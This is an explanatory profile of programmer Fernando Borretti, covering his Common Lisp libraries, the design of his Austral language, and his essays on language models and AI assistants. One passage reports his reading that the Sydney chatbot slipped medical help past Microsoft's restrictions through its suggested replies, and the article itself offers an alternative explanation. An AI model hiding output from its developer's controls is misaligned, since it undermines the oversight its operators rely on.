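# Fernando Borretti: software engineer, designer of the Austral language and essayist on AI

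## His career as a programmer and his Common Lisp projects

Fernando Borretti is a software engineer and essayist who lives in Australia. He wrote open-source software in Common Lisp for years before introducing Austral, a small programming language he designed, in December 2022. Common Lisp is the older of the two languages. Programmers read him for these projects and for his essays on how programming languages ought to work. He also writes about artificial intelligence, and in a newsletter he began in August 2026, he explains how he went from excitement about AI to alarm.

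### Paid work

Borretti says he has spent most of his career building backend web services, the programs that run on a company's servers, store its data and answer requests from a website or app. On his consulting page, he also offers work in Rust, a fast modern programming language, in SQL, the language used to query most databases, and on compilers. Compilers translate the code a person writes into a form a machine can run, and they can reject code that breaks the language's rules. He lists no employers, job titles or dates on the page.

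Borretti has described one job at length, again without naming the company. *Two Years of Rust* covers the two years he spent writing the backend of an online product for businesses. He had read papers on Rust and its specification while designing Austral, so he knew the fine points of its memory rules, but the longest Rust program he had written before the job was about 60 lines. He was contributing code within a day or two of starting.

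Before Rust, Borretti worked in Python, which he remembers mostly with anxiety. Much of the difference is due to their type systems, the rules that sort a program's values into kinds (numbers, text, user records) and determine what a program may do with each kind. Rust's compiler checks those rules before the program runs, whereas in Python many such mistakes surface only when the faulty line executes. Borretti writes that he doesn't really know how to debug Rust programs because he never had to. The bugs that remained were mostly misunderstandings of what the software was meant to do. This is one programmer's memory, and he had already built a checker much like Rust's by then, so his easy start is probably a poor guide to a beginner's experience. He partly concedes this, doubting that writing your own compiler scales as a teaching method.

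Two consulting clients describe his work in testimonials on his site. One, Iceberg Quantum, is a startup that designs architectures for error-tolerant quantum computers. Its co-founder and chief technology officer, Sam Smith, says the company brought Borretti in to make its approach to software more professional as it grew. He helped build its cloud infrastructure, pipelines that automatically test and release its code, and tools that sped up research and made results easier to reproduce.

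Harmony Intelligence sells an AI agent that reads the source code of web applications and attacks them to find security holes. Elysha Png, the chief of staff, writes that Borretti built benchmarks for the agent from real vulnerability research and checked its findings on real audits to remove false positives, meaning reported holes that did not exist. Png adds that the firm has so far delivered no false positives to customers. People like Borretti were filtering the findings, so this record doesn't measure the agent's accuracy on its own. Both testimonials are undated and Borretti chose to publish them, so they are better evidence of the work he did than of its quality.

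### Common Lisp and what a macro does

Common Lisp is a general-purpose language that dates from the early 1980s, according to FreeBSD. LispWorks' *Common Lisp Documentation* describes its official standard as nearly 1,100 pages long, covering nearly a thousand functions and variables. The language changes very little, which Borretti considers an advantage because a program written today should still run in thirty years.

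The stronger attraction was macros. A macro is code that writes other code before the program runs, and it lets programmers add constructs that the language's designers left out. One of the examples that Borretti gives in *why lisp syntax works* is called `if-let`. It computes a value, gives it a name, and then does one thing if the value exists and another if it does not. A simple version takes three lines:

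```lisp
(defmacro if-let ((var condition) then else)
  `(let ((,var ,condition))
     (if ,var ,then ,else)))
```

The backquote at the start of the second line opens a template, and each comma marks a slot for the macro to fill. Suppose a programmer writes this:

```lisp
(if-let (user (find-user "ana"))
  (greet user)
  (show-login))
```

Before the program runs, Lisp replaces it with this:

```lisp
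(let ((user (find-user "ana")))
  (if user (greet user) (show-login)))
```

An ordinary function would not work here because Lisp evaluates a function's arguments before calling it, so the program would try to greet the user and show the login screen every time. A macro receives the arguments as unexecuted code and places each one where it should go.

Other languages also have macros, but Borretti argues that they work unusually well in Lisp because its syntax is uniform. Nearly everything in a Lisp program, whether a sum, a loop or a function definition, is written as a pair of parentheses containing an operator followed by its arguments, so one macro facility can rearrange any part of a program. For contrast, he prints part of the grammar of a single SQL command, `ALTER TABLE`. SQL has so many special forms that nobody can write macros for it in this way.

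In LambdaClass' *Interview with Fernando Borretti about Austral*, Borretti recalls that as a younger programmer he thought it was very good that Lisp made every programmer a language designer, able to add in seconds a feature that Java programmers had spent years begging for.

He has since become suspicious of technical arguments for unusual languages. He wrote in *You Can Choose Tools That Make You Happy* (2025) that people pick Lisp or Smalltalk because they feel drawn to the heroic age of computing research, and find technical reasons afterwards. He thinks that feeling is a good enough reason to choose a language, as long as people don't disguise it as a cost-benefit calculation.

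### The libraries

Borretti lists more than fifty pieces of Common Lisp software on his projects page. Many are tiny, such as one that finds an open network port and another that measures the width of a terminal window. He says he turns any part of a project that might be useful elsewhere into a separate library. Most of the larger projects date from 2014 and 2015, and he published many of them on the code-hosting site GitHub under the name eudoxia0.

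Crane is an object-relational mapper for Lisp, a library that translates between the objects in a program and the rows in a database's tables. The programmer defines a table with a `deftable` form, for instance a `user` with a unique name and an age that defaults to 18. A macro expands the form into the code that maps objects to the table, and Crane can alter the table when the definition changes. On his page for *Crane*, Borretti promises not to force anyone into one view of how databases should work. Programmers can use a simple interface for simple lookups, a query language written in Lisp for harder ones, or plain SQL. eudox posted *Crane* (2014) on the forum Hacker News on 6 June 2014, and the post received 99 points and 30 comments.

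Lucerne is a framework for building websites. It lets a programmer define what each address returns, such as "Hello" followed by the name for `/greet/:name`. In *Lucerne*, Borretti credits most of its design to Flask, a small Python framework. Lucerne runs on Clack, a layer that hides the differences between web servers, so a site can move to a faster server without a rewrite. The repository dates from November 2014, and Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source code, dates its last change to July 2019.

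Codex produces documentation by combining prose that a programmer writes with the short descriptions beside each function in the code. Borretti put the step that extracts these descriptions into a separate library, and according to eudoxia0's *docparser*, Quickdocs, a documentation site for Lisp libraries, also uses it. In the notes to *Codex* (2014), Borretti still describes PDF manuals as coming "in the near future".

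None of the three projects is maintained today. Lucerne's repository has been read-only since 7 January 2025 and Codex's since 14 January. Crane was archived the same month, according to *crane*, an entry in CLiki, a wiki for Lisp programmers. The archive notices give no reason.

Borretti's *State of the Common Lisp Ecosystem, 2015*, written in August of that year, may have lasted better than his code from the same period. It surveyed the available libraries field by field and recommended which ones to settle on. He complained that newcomers faced too many options, and he thought anyone who asked for a library should hear only about the best one. His own projects had added to those options. Lucerne was one of three web frameworks built on Clack, and Crane was one of two fairly complete database mappers. The blog Lisp Journey's *state of the common lisp ecosystem 2020* (2021) acknowledged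 his article as its basis and reused his introduction, which is some of the clearest outside evidence that other Lisp programmers found his work useful.

### Macros for C, and a change of mind

His early views are clearest in cmacro, a project he began in April 2014. It brings Lisp-style macros to C, the language of most operating systems. The programmer writes a pattern and a template, and a separate program rewrites the file before the C compiler processes it. With the `unless` macro from eudoxia0's *cmacro*, the line `unless(buffer.empty)` becomes `if(!(buffer.empty))`, where the exclamation mark means "not". By late 2024 the project had 887 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, according to Ecosyste.ms' *cmacro*.

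In the project notes, he defended the idea by arguing that macros are more for the programmer's benefit than for safety or speed. He wrote that macros turn a language from a tool into building material. Macros can remove repetition that functions cannot. For example, Common Lisp's `WITH-OPEN-FILE` opens a file, runs some code on it and closes it, so programmers don't have to write out those steps each time.

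By the time of the LambdaClass interview he had changed his mind. He says he wanted expressive power when he was younger, but after ten years of cleaning up other people's code he wanted "fewer nightmares". Macros make everyone a language designer, and he now thinks "most people should not be anywhere near language design". His example of a nightmare is a large business codebase in which every data type carries half a dozen annotations, one for the database, another for network messages and so on, and each runs code from an outside library. "The code you see on the page is not what's running", so nobody can trace an error or predict what a change will do.

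His own examples from 2014 show the problem. One cmacro macro, `aif`, stores the result of a test in a variable called `it`. A reader who sees `write_string(it, text)` further down will not find a declaration of `it` anywhere in the file. Another macro, `forEach`, is meant to run code on every item in a collection. The loop it generates advances a counter but never fetches the next item, so it would process the first item repeatedly. This bug is not visible where the macro is used, so a programmer would have to read the expansion to find it.

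He instead recommends build-time code generation, in which a separate program writes ordinary source files for the compiler. Programmers can read those files, debug them and keep them in the project's history, and the files stay separate from handwritten code. His cmacro already did some of this, since it outputs a plain C file that anyone can open. But its macros sit in the middle of the handwritten source, and he later came to dislike mixing the two.

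A good reply from the Lisp side is that a code generator needs instructions, and their notation tends to grow into a language of its own. The programmer bo-tato (2023), in *adventures in the land of lisp*, compares two tools for reading binary file formats. Kaitai Struct generates code, and its makers had to invent a small expression language to handle complicated formats. The Lisp library lisp-binary uses macros, so its users write Lisp. bo-tato sees the same pattern in server configuration, where simple settings files slowly acquire loops, conditions and inheritance, each with its own syntax. If that is right, Borretti's remedy can recreate the ill-defined private languages he wanted to escape.

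Lisp programmers can also inspect the code a macro produces with the standard function `macroexpand`, but a generated file kept with the project is already there for any colleague reviewing a change. That difference may hardly matter in a small team of skilled people. Borretti is thinking of large codebases and ordinary teams, and he grants that macros might work among brilliant language designers who also write good documentation. His evidence is his own decade of repair work, which makes the danger credible but doesn't show how often macros cause more trouble than they save.

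Borretti still calls Common Lisp the gold standard for writing macros, and he published an article on doing astronomical calculations in it nine days before he introduced Austral. He argues that Lisp's macros depend on a rare combination of uniform syntax, macros that can run any code, and a style of working inside a live program, where writing code and running it blur together. He thinks languages without that combination should do away with macros, though for Rust, which has them, he advises only that programmers use them with restraint.

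During the cmacro years, Borretti believed that no language yet combined powerful macros with the control of a systems programming language, which is used for low-level software where speed matters and the programmer manages memory directly. He had already tried to fill this gap with a language called Corvus. His projects page lists two related experiments. Interim is a low-level Lisp that settles memory management before the program runs, and L0 is a Lisp with linear types, whose values a program must use exactly once. After he changed his mind, he kept the low-level control and linear types in Austral but left out macros.

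## Austral: a small systems language with linear types and capabilities

Borretti wanted a systems language small enough for one person to understand completely, and whose code would still compile thirty years later. *Introducing Austral* defines simplicity as the amount of information it takes to describe a system. By that measure Python is complex, even though people find it easy to use. A programmer should be able to read Austral's specification from start to finish and then know the whole language, and two people should never disagree about what a basic program does.

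Borretti takes the thirty-year figure from Common Lisp, where old code keeps working. In the *Introduction* to Austral's specification, he says the way to achieve this is to design carefully at the start and then refuse new features. Austral's small size also makes its compiler easier to replace. Anima Omnium (2023), in *What Austral Proves*, quotes him as saying that if the compiler's source code disappeared, rewriting it from the specification would be trivial. The specification is about 100 pages long, and roughly half of it explains his reasons. Nobody can test a thirty-year promise yet, and Austral lacks an official standard like Common Lisp's, so its author can still change the specification.

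### Why he didn't settle for Rust

Rust gives programmers direct control of memory and catches most memory mistakes before the program runs. Borretti likes it, uses it at work and calls its tools a joy. But he told LambdaClass that he objects to its pragmatism, because "the problem with pragmatism is that it never ends". Each new feature solves somebody's problem, and designers can rarely remove one later. Large companies fund much of the work on languages, so they lobby for features that suit their needs.

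Borretti doesn't think Rust's designers were wrong. He says Rust would probably have been less successful without its many small conveniences, and that fewer people would have built servers in it without async, its way of handling many waiting tasks at once. This is an awkward admission because Austral leaves those features out.

Borretti gives Rust much of the credit for Austral's design, as the only language in industrial use with anything like linear types. He also names Cyclone, a research dialect of C, for its ideas about managing memory in regions. Type classes, which let one operation such as printing work on many types, come from Haskell 98. He credits Standard ML for its module system and Ada for its syntax, modules and ideas about security.

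### One file and three mistakes

A program that writes to a file has to open it, write to it as often as needed, and close it once. Most languages don't enforce these rules. A programmer can forget to close the file, close it twice, or write to it after closing it, and may not find out until the program misbehaves. The same mistakes with memory cause crashes and security holes.

Austral divides types into two groups. A program may copy values of free types, such as numbers, as often as it likes, but it must use each value of a linear type exactly once. Anything that contains a linear value becomes linear too, so a programmer can't escape the rule by packing a file inside a larger record. The official tutorial, Austral's *linear types*, explains this with a small file library. A shortened version looks like this:

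```
type File: Linear;
function open(path: String): File;
function write(file: File, text: String): File;
function close(file: File): Unit;
```

`Unit` means that `close` returns nothing of interest. A correct program passes the file along from line to line:

```
let f0: File := open("notes.txt");
let f1: File := write(f0, "First line");
let f2: File := write(f1, "Second line");
close(f2);
```

Each call to `write` uses up the file it receives and returns a fresh one. The call to `close` uses up the last one and returns no file, so there is nothing left to misuse. The compiler rejects all three mistakes:

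```
-- Closing the file twice
let f: File := open("notes.txt");
close(f);
close(f);                             -- error: f is already used up

-- Writing after closing
let f: File := open("notes.txt");
close(f);
let g: File := write(f, "Too late");  -- error: f is already used up

-- Forgetting to close
let f: File := open("notes.txt");
let g: File := write(f, "First line");
                                      -- error: nothing uses g
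```

In the correct program, `f0`, `f1` and `f2` all refer to the same open file. The library keeps an ordinary file handle inside the linear type. `write` takes the handle out, passes it to C's file functions and wraps it again. Linear types can't check that the C functions work correctly, so the guarantee depends on the library's author.

A value must also be used exactly once on every path through the code. If one branch of an `if` closes the file, the other branch has to use it up as well. A loop can't close a file that the program opened outside the loop, because the loop might run twice or not at all. The compiler rejects such a loop even when it obviously runs once. In *How Austral's Linear Type Checker Works*, Borretti argues against making the compiler recognise such cases, because there is no end to them and programmers would have to keep learning exceptions instead of learning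 the rules once.

### Borrowing, and how the checker keeps track

Taken literally, the rule means that a function measuring the length of a list uses up the list, so it has to return the list along with the length. Borrowing solves this by giving temporary access to a linear value without using it up. Writing `&f` lends the file for reading, and `&!f` lends it for changes too. The receiving function can't close the file in either case. Borretti says he stole the idea "lock, stock, and barrel from Rust".

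A borrowed reference must not outlive the thing it points to. In Austral, each reference's type includes a region, a label for the stretch of code where the reference is valid. The label doesn't exist outside that stretch, so a programmer can't declare a variable there to hold the reference. This saves the compiler a lot of analysis.

The checker goes through a function in the order it will run and gives each linear variable one of four states. It also notes how many loops surround the variable's definition. For a function that opens a file, borrows it for a while and closes it, the record looks like this:

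| Step | State of `f` afterwards |
|---|---|
| `let f: File := open("notes.txt");` | Unconsumed |
| A block that borrows `f` for reading begins | Borrowed for reading |
| The block ends | Unconsumed |
| `close(f);` | Consumed |

The fourth state, borrowed for writing, works like the second but forbids any other use of the variable during the block. A program can consume a variable only while that variable is unconsumed, so closing the file inside the block would be an error. The checker follows each branch of an `if` separately and compares the states at the end. Every linear variable must be consumed when the checker reaches a `return`.

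Borretti puts the whole checker at about 600 lines of OCaml, including comments and error messages. Anima Omnium cites this as proof that compilers can enforce safe use of resources without Rust's complexity. But the same review notes that Rust works out more precisely how long a reference needs to last, so it accepts some valid programs that Austral rejects. The checker is small partly because it makes programmers fit their code to simple rules.

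### Capabilities: a library that can't reach the network

Modern programs rely on hundreds or thousands of libraries written by strangers, and in most languages each library can do anything the program can do. Borretti's example is left-pad, a library that adds spaces to the start of text. A malicious version could read a programmer's home directory and send its contents to a server, without any change to the line of code that calls it. Programmers call this a supply chain attack.

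In *How Capabilities Work in Austral*, Borretti's remedy is to make privileged code require a capability, a value that serves as a permission slip. An honest padding function and a suspicious one would look different:

```
function leftPad(text: String, width: Index): String;

generic [R: Region]
function leftPad(net: &![NetworkCapability, R],
                 text: String, width: Index): String;
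```

The first version cannot open a connection. The second needs the caller to lend it network access, and a programmer would have good reason to ask why.

All authority starts at the program's entry point, the function `main`, which receives a value called the root capability. Borretti recommends taking what the program needs from the root and then giving the root up:

```
function main(root: RootCapability): ExitCode is
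    let net: NetworkCapability := acquireNetwork(&!root);
    surrenderRoot(root);
    runWeatherApp(net);
    return ExitSuccess();
end;
```

After the second line of the body, no ordinary code in this program can gain access to the disk. The weather app can narrow access further by opening a connection to one server and lending a library only that connection. A program can narrow file access in the same way, from the whole filesystem to one directory or a single file. Code that holds a capability for a directory can reach the files below it but not the directory above, provided the library's author guards against `..`, which means "one level up".

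Capabilities are linear values, so code can use one up or pass it on but can't keep a copy. Austral also has no global variables in which a library could store a capability for later use. The module system guards against forgery because only the module that defines a capability can create one, and a well-designed module does so only for callers that present a more powerful capability.

Capabilities aren't necessarily unique. A program can take two network capabilities from the root, which is useful when a web server and a database client both need one. Taking two terminal capabilities can cause problems, since two parts of a program could then write over each other's output. Borretti relies on the programmer's discipline to prevent this, which is odd because he argues in the same article that discipline doesn't fix security problems.

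LambdaClass asked whether he had borrowed the idea from `pledge`, a feature of the OpenBSD operating system that lets a running program give up kinds of system access. He thinks he knew of it at the time and wishes he had kept a lab notebook. In both systems, a program starts with every permission and cannot regain any it gives up. `pledge` works from a fixed list of system operations, whereas Austral can restrict access to an individual file or other object. He grants elsewhere that operating-system controls have the advantage of being able to contain untrusted code in any language.

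Austral's biggest gap is code that calls other languages. Any module that does so must carry an "unsafe" label, but nothing forces anyone to read it, and such a module can ignore capabilities altogether. "You can still have supply-chain attacks in Austral", Borretti writes. The label does let an auditor concentrate on the unsafe modules instead of reading every line. He has sketched a stricter version in which each unsafe operation would need its own capability, though even a call to C's sine function would then require one.

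### What he left out

Austral has no macros, for the reasons Borretti gave after his Lisp years. It has no garbage collector, which would find and free unused memory while a program runs, mainly because one would make the language's runtime too complex. It also has no rules for which arithmetic operation comes first, so a programmer must write `a + (b * c)` with the parentheses.

Borretti argues strongly against type inference, in which the compiler works out types that programmers leave out. He told LambdaClass it was "a science experiment that broke its cage and escaped the lab". He objects that the compiler can't distinguish a mistake from what the programmer intended. If a programmer makes a mistake in Java, the compiler usually points to it. In OCaml, the compiler may use the mistake to infer the types of other values and then report a baffling contradiction hundreds of lines away. The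 programmer then has to add types by hand, as Java would have required from the start, until the real error shows up.

He also thinks type inference saves the writer moments but makes every later reader spend minutes working out the types. Many code editors display the missing types, but that doesn't help someone reading a change on GitHub. He allows one good use, for `None`, a value that means "nothing here". `None` doesn't show what type of thing is missing, so without inference the programmer has to write the type out.

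This argument is stronger against OCaml than against Rust. Rust requires types on a function's inputs and outputs and infers them only inside the function, so a mistake can't spread as far. Austral requires them inside functions too, where the benefit is mostly readability. Borretti follows this practice himself. He wrote Austral's compiler in OCaml, and the code he has published from it gives types for most local variables, although OCaml doesn't require them.

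### The costs he admits

Linear types make code longer because programmers have to call a destructor, the function that disposes of a value, for every file, connection and even string. Rust avoids this with affine types, whose values can be used at most once, and its compiler disposes of any values left over.

One advantage of closing a file by hand is that the programmer can find out if closing fails. Rust ignores any error when it closes a file automatically, whereas an Austral library can make `close` return a result that the programmer has to deal with.

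The second drawback of linear types is that they conflict with exceptions, the usual way of reporting an error by jumping out of the current code to a handler elsewhere. In *Linear Types and Exceptions*, Borretti describes a program that opens a file, writes to it and then hits an error just before the line that closes it. A simple linear checker would accept the program because its text uses each value once, but the jump skips the closing line and leaves the file open. Adding another `close` to the handler doesn't solve the problem, because if the error came after the first `close`, the handler would close the file a second time.

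Austral has no exceptions. Foreseeable failures, such as a missing file, are ordinary values that the program must handle, while bugs, such as dividing by zero, stop the whole program at once without any cleanup. Borretti defends stopping without cleanup partly on security grounds, since an attacker might exploit the recovery code.

The operating system normally reclaims a crashed program's memory and open files, but it doesn't clean up everything. The specification gives the example of a build tool that crashes before deleting its output directory and then can't restart because the directory already exists. On small devices without an operating system, nothing cleans up after a crash. So the promise that a program will release everything it acquires holds only if the program doesn't hit a bug that crashes it.

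### What other programmers made of it

The most detailed outside review comes from the programmer behind alopex.li (2023), who was designing a rival small language called Garnet and spent a morning reading Austral's specification. The reviewer admired the research and Borretti's willingness to accept the consequences of his principles, but disliked most of the results, and thought "tedious" too mild a word for calling every destructor by hand. Garnet would dispose of values automatically in the 97% of cases where nothing special happens, and let programmers write their own destructors for the rest. That would keep the main benefit of linear types for the awkward cases, but it would also allow the hidden function calls that Borretti wanted to abolish.

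The reviewer also found an apparent ambiguity in Austral's syntax, which is supposed to have none. `&!` borrows a value for writing, but `&` and `!` also have their own meanings, so `&!x` could be read two ways. The reviewer complained more broadly that Austral is designed for people who plan a program fully before writing it, when people often understand a problem only once they are well into writing the code. The reviewer would not use Austral for everyday projects or paid work.

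Anima Omnium was much warmer and hoped Austral would find a niche, perhaps in safety-critical devices, but still advised against building a company on it. Anima Omnium also predicted that Austral would have to revisit its strict borrowing rules, as Rust did. Both reviews date from the first months after the language's release, and neither describes writing a substantial program in it, so they are more informative about its design than about using it over time.

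### From 2018 to the latest activity

Borretti created the project's repository on 25 September 2018, more than four years before he introduced the language. *Design of the Austral Compiler* describes a deliberately simple program of about 12,000 lines that translates Austral into C for an ordinary C compiler to build. An earlier version produced C++ and relied on C++ to handle generic code, which works on many types. Small differences between the two languages' type systems caused baffling bugs and hid others, so he wrote the handling of generic code himself.

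The compiler processes a whole program at once, which would be slow for large projects. Borretti says in the project notes that there isn't enough Austral code for this to matter in practice.

At the time of the interview, which appeared on 24 December 2023 according to LambdaClass' *Programming Languages* page, the standard library still offered little beyond simple containers and type classes. Borretti had not chosen a concurrency model. He said he didn't know enough about the options and would rather wait for a clearly right answer than tie the language to whatever was fashionable.

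A few outsiders tried the language. GitHub lists a May 2024 report that the compiler had produced C code that would not compile, and a request from the same month for a way to detect the end of terminal input. Ecosyste.ms counted 1,116 stars in October 2024. A later record, vic's *austral/austral*, gives 1,413 stars in November 2025 and dates the last code upload to 28 July 2025. Its notes still list a larger standard library, build tools and a package manager as future work, the same three next steps Borretti named when he introduced Austral.

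In that first article, he also reported promising results from teaching Austral to ChatGPT in conversation, and he wanted to train one of OpenAI's large language models (LLMs) to write it. Austral keeps a module's public interface separate from the code behind it, so he imagined designing the interface himself and having the model write the code. When LambdaClass asked him a year later about working with other languages, he dismissed the effort of connecting Austral directly to C++. In the future, he said, "we'll just have an LLM port the entire C++ codebase over".

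## The blog and his first essays on AI, 2023 to mid-2026

Borretti published about a hundred articles on borretti.me between 2015 and June 2026, nearly a third of them in 2023. Most are about programming languages and software tools. He also often writes about spaced repetition, a study method in which the learner reviews each flashcard at growing intervals, timed to come shortly before they would forget it. The site also has a fiction section, with several pieces from November 2022 and *Julia* from February 2026.

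In May 2026, Borretti wrote about a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship. In June, having already finished 80 books that year, he gave advice on reading more. Later that month he wrote about politics, beginning with people who believed in 1914 that the rich would never let a ruinous war happen. He likes blunt claims, historical comparisons and dark jokes, such as describing a cruise ship as an open-air experiment for racing a pathogen through elderly passengers.

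Borretti's Twitter handle is @zetalyrae. The notes to Func Prog Podcast's *#6 Fernando Borretti* (2025), a two-hour conversation about Austral and compilers, list it beside his website. He uses the same name on Hacker News, where he argues with readers of his essays.

### The case that language models understand

Borretti published *And Yet It Understands* on 22 February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In it he admits he had been sceptical of deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data. He had thought that multiplying matrices would no more lead to intelligence than piling up chairs would lead to the Moon. A more rigorous thinker, he says, would have started paying attention around 2014. He started only when the image generator DALL-E became generally available, and he was astonished for days. He concluded that people who are repeatedly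 surprised by AI have a wrong picture of the world and should correct that picture quickly.

He was arguing against people who called language models "stochastic parrots", "blurry JPEGs" or a "Markov chain on steroids". A Markov chain here is a simple program that picks each word based on which words usually follow the previous few.

A large language model also predicts words, but in a more complicated way. It is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds it a piece of text such as "The capital of France is", and the network gives a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. The program compares these probabilities with the token that came next in the text, then adjusts each weight slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text.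 The finished model writes by predicting one token, adding it to the text and predicting again. To make it answer requests instead of just continuing text, developers train it further on instructions and good responses, which they call fine-tuning.

Borretti describes this more loosely, with a wrong guess getting the neurons "scrambled a bit", and he warns that his sketch is incomplete and speculative. He argues that simple methods can predict text only up to a certain accuracy, because an intelligent writer can always write something that word statistics would not predict. To predict more accurately, a network needs some compressed model of the world the text describes, and he expects training to find one if the network is large enough. People designed only the training procedure, not the method that the finished network uses.

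His main evidence came from a Twitter thread about InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions in English. It also followed instructions in other languages. Borretti thinks that if the model learns to summarise articles from English examples and a user then asks for a summary in Spanish, it has to turn both the lesson and the request into concepts, work out the answer in concepts, and put the result into Spanish.

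Borretti argues that at some point the simplest explanation of a model's output is that it understands what it is writing, and he thought GPT-3 was well past that point. He rejects the objection that the model has simply memorised a great many replies. A table pairing every possible conversation with a good reply could pass for a person without understanding anything, but he says it wouldn't fit in the universe. A rough calculation supports him. If only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would still be 10<sup>100</sup> possible messages of a hundred words, while the observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. He puts GPT-3 at 800 gibibytes, which fits on a household disk, so it must throw away most of the detail in its training text and keep general patterns.

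The calculation rules out a complete table of replies, but Borretti also says that only general intelligence could compress the table enough. A pocket calculator replaces an enormous multiplication table with a few rules, and hardly anyone thinks it understands numbers. So his case depends on how many different things GPT-3 could do, and especially on the jump between languages. That jump was slightly smaller than he supposed. OpenAI estimated that at least 96% of InstructGPT's fine-tuning data was in English, so the data may have included a few examples in other languages.

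Borretti also says that a Chinese room couldn't do this. In the philosopher John Searle's 1980 thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook, so well that people outside the room think he understands them. Borretti treats the rulebook as a giant table of replies, but Searle's rulebook could be any computer program. In principle, the man could carry out GPT-3's calculations with pencil and paper and still not know what the messages meant. The model's size doesn't affect this argument. A common reply to Searle is that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. Borretti needs a reply like this but doesn't give one.

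The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and their co-authors had a different objection when they introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots" in 2021. They argued that a language model learns which words go together without access to what the words mean, and that its fluency misleads readers, who supply the meaning themselves.

Later research gave Borretti better evidence than he had in 2023. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same internal features, representing smallness and opposites, were active in all three languages, while other features determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the signal for "opposite" with one for "synonym", the model produced synonyms in each language. This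 process is close to the one Borretti had guessed.

The same researchers found that the model adds two-digit numbers partly with a small memorised table of final digits. When they asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as schoolchildren do. A model can evidently have general concepts, use lookup tables for some tasks and describe its own method incorrectly. The shared concepts make it hard to argue that a model only strings words together, though a critic can still ask what connects those concepts to the world, or whether the model is conscious.

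Borretti is less careful in an addendum about Sydney, a chatbot that Microsoft had just told to tone down its intensity. A user told Sydney that a toddler was gravely ill after eating green potatoes and that the family couldn't afford a doctor. Sydney ended the conversation, but the replies it suggested for the user to click included "Solanine poisoning can be treated if caught early." Borretti took this as help that Sydney had hidden from its censor. It could equally be that Microsoft restricted the main replies more tightly than the suggestions.

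### Agents and their scaffolding

By January 2024, Borretti was more interested in why such capable models got so little done on their own. In *Thoughts on LLM Agents*, he called LLMs the most important invention since the Internet and compared them to a tireless polymath who forgets everything after about ten minutes. The forgetting comes from the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once.

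An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly, keeps notes between calls and manages a list of tasks. Borretti couldn't find one that would take a description of a software change and have the change ready an hour later. Agents repeated themselves or strayed from the task. Some split a task into smaller ones, one of which was simply "do the work", and then kept splitting that one without end. GitHub Copilot, which completes code as a programmer types, made him about 40% more productive by his rough estimate. He was unsure whether agents needed more specialised or more complicated software around the model, or just better models.

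Two years later, in a small experiment for *Letting Claude Play Text Adventures*, he connected Anthropic's Claude models to *Anchorhead*, a horror game played by typing commands, which takes hundreds of turns to win. The simplest version of his program sent Claude the whole history of the game each turn. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 solved the first puzzle, breaking into an estate agent's office, in about ten turns and reached the game's second day after 150 to 200. But by turn 350 each request contained more than 40,000 tokens, and he was running out of credits.

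He then showed Claude only the last five turns and let it keep notes. Requests were still only about 10,000 tokens long at turn 500, but Claude played much worse. It needed about 250 turns to get the keys to its character's house, then walked around town taking redundant notes until it reached the turn limit. In a smaller game Claude had written, it got stuck trying to climb down a well, and realised it was stuck only when its last twenty or so notes were all about the well. Borretti's evidence was limited to a handful of runs with one crude notebook, because he ran out of time to test better kinds of memory, such as a separate map and task list.

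### Why AI assistants change little for most people

By the time Borretti published *Human Bottlenecks* on 18 May 2026, he thought that agents had become useful only once the models were good enough, and that no amount of software around GPT-2 would make it perform like GPT-5. He now applied the same reasoning to people, arguing that an AI assistant is a scaffold around a person and doesn't change the person.

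Many people feel they should be getting more out of AI, and they imagine a tutor, an executive assistant or a keeper of notes that would make them ten times as productive. Borretti thinks most of them lack what Andy Matuschak, who works on tools for learning, calls a "serious context of use". The people who tell him they want AI to write their flashcards don't use flashcards. Even if the ghost of the mathematician John von Neumann lived in their laptop, he argues, they would work through one chapter on a topic and forget it. He thinks this is probably rational, since their jobs don't require the topic and they could study countless others instead. His test for any proposed assistant is to go through a real day at work and list exactly what it could have done to make a difference.

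He is most critical of people who build elaborate collections of notes, having been one himself. He describes them as bloggers who take notes about how to take notes, never as historians working through thousands of sources. He expects an AI that connects those notes to produce one more unfinished project.

Other people do have serious work, but lack the motivation, intelligence or knowledge to do more of it. Borretti's strongest argument is about knowledge. The engineer Claude Shannon saw that circuits could carry out logic because he remembered Boolean algebra, then an obscure branch of mathematics. Someone who had never heard of it wouldn't have known to ask about it. AI can help people learn, but it can't put knowledge into their memory. Borretti therefore concludes that educated and motivated people gain the most from AI, and that education has become more valuable.

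One reader on Hacker News objected that this treats motivation and judgment as fixed, when AI can change the conditions under which they arise. Teachers and deadlines are external too, and they get people to do work they would never have done alone. A tutor that clears up a beginner's confusion at once might well get that person past chapter one. The reader offered no evidence that this happens often. Borretti has little evidence that it doesn't, because he relies on his own experience and on people he has met or seen online.

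Two other readers on Hacker News compared the essay with their own experience. One had built a flashcard app with AI and learned more Polish in six months than other languages in years. That reader already used flashcards heavily and knew what the existing apps lacked, and so was the sort of person Borretti expects to benefit. The other said that AI had led to more started projects but no more finished ones. A third reader pointed out that historians with enormous collections of notes may well exist but be too busy to post about their notes, so Borretti would rarely come across these people.

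The essayist Gwern explains the same pattern differently. Even famous people with very little time never delegated most of their tasks to human assistants. Delegating requires people to reorganise their lives and write down context they normally keep in their heads, and not everyone is willing to do that. Gwern couldn't get a publishable essay by giving a person or a model a one-sentence idea and a large archive of notes. On this account, a clever and motivated person might get little from AI, but might get much more after a tedious month of writing things down.

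Borretti's conclusion about education also holds only if AI still needs an educated person to ask the questions and judge the answers. One commenter compared human minds to fine Swiss watches, whose craftsmanship stopped mattering for accuracy once quartz watches kept better time. Borretti raises this possibility only briefly, asking what use the human would be if the AI did all the thinking. He took it much more seriously later in 2026.

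### Writing as a way of thinking

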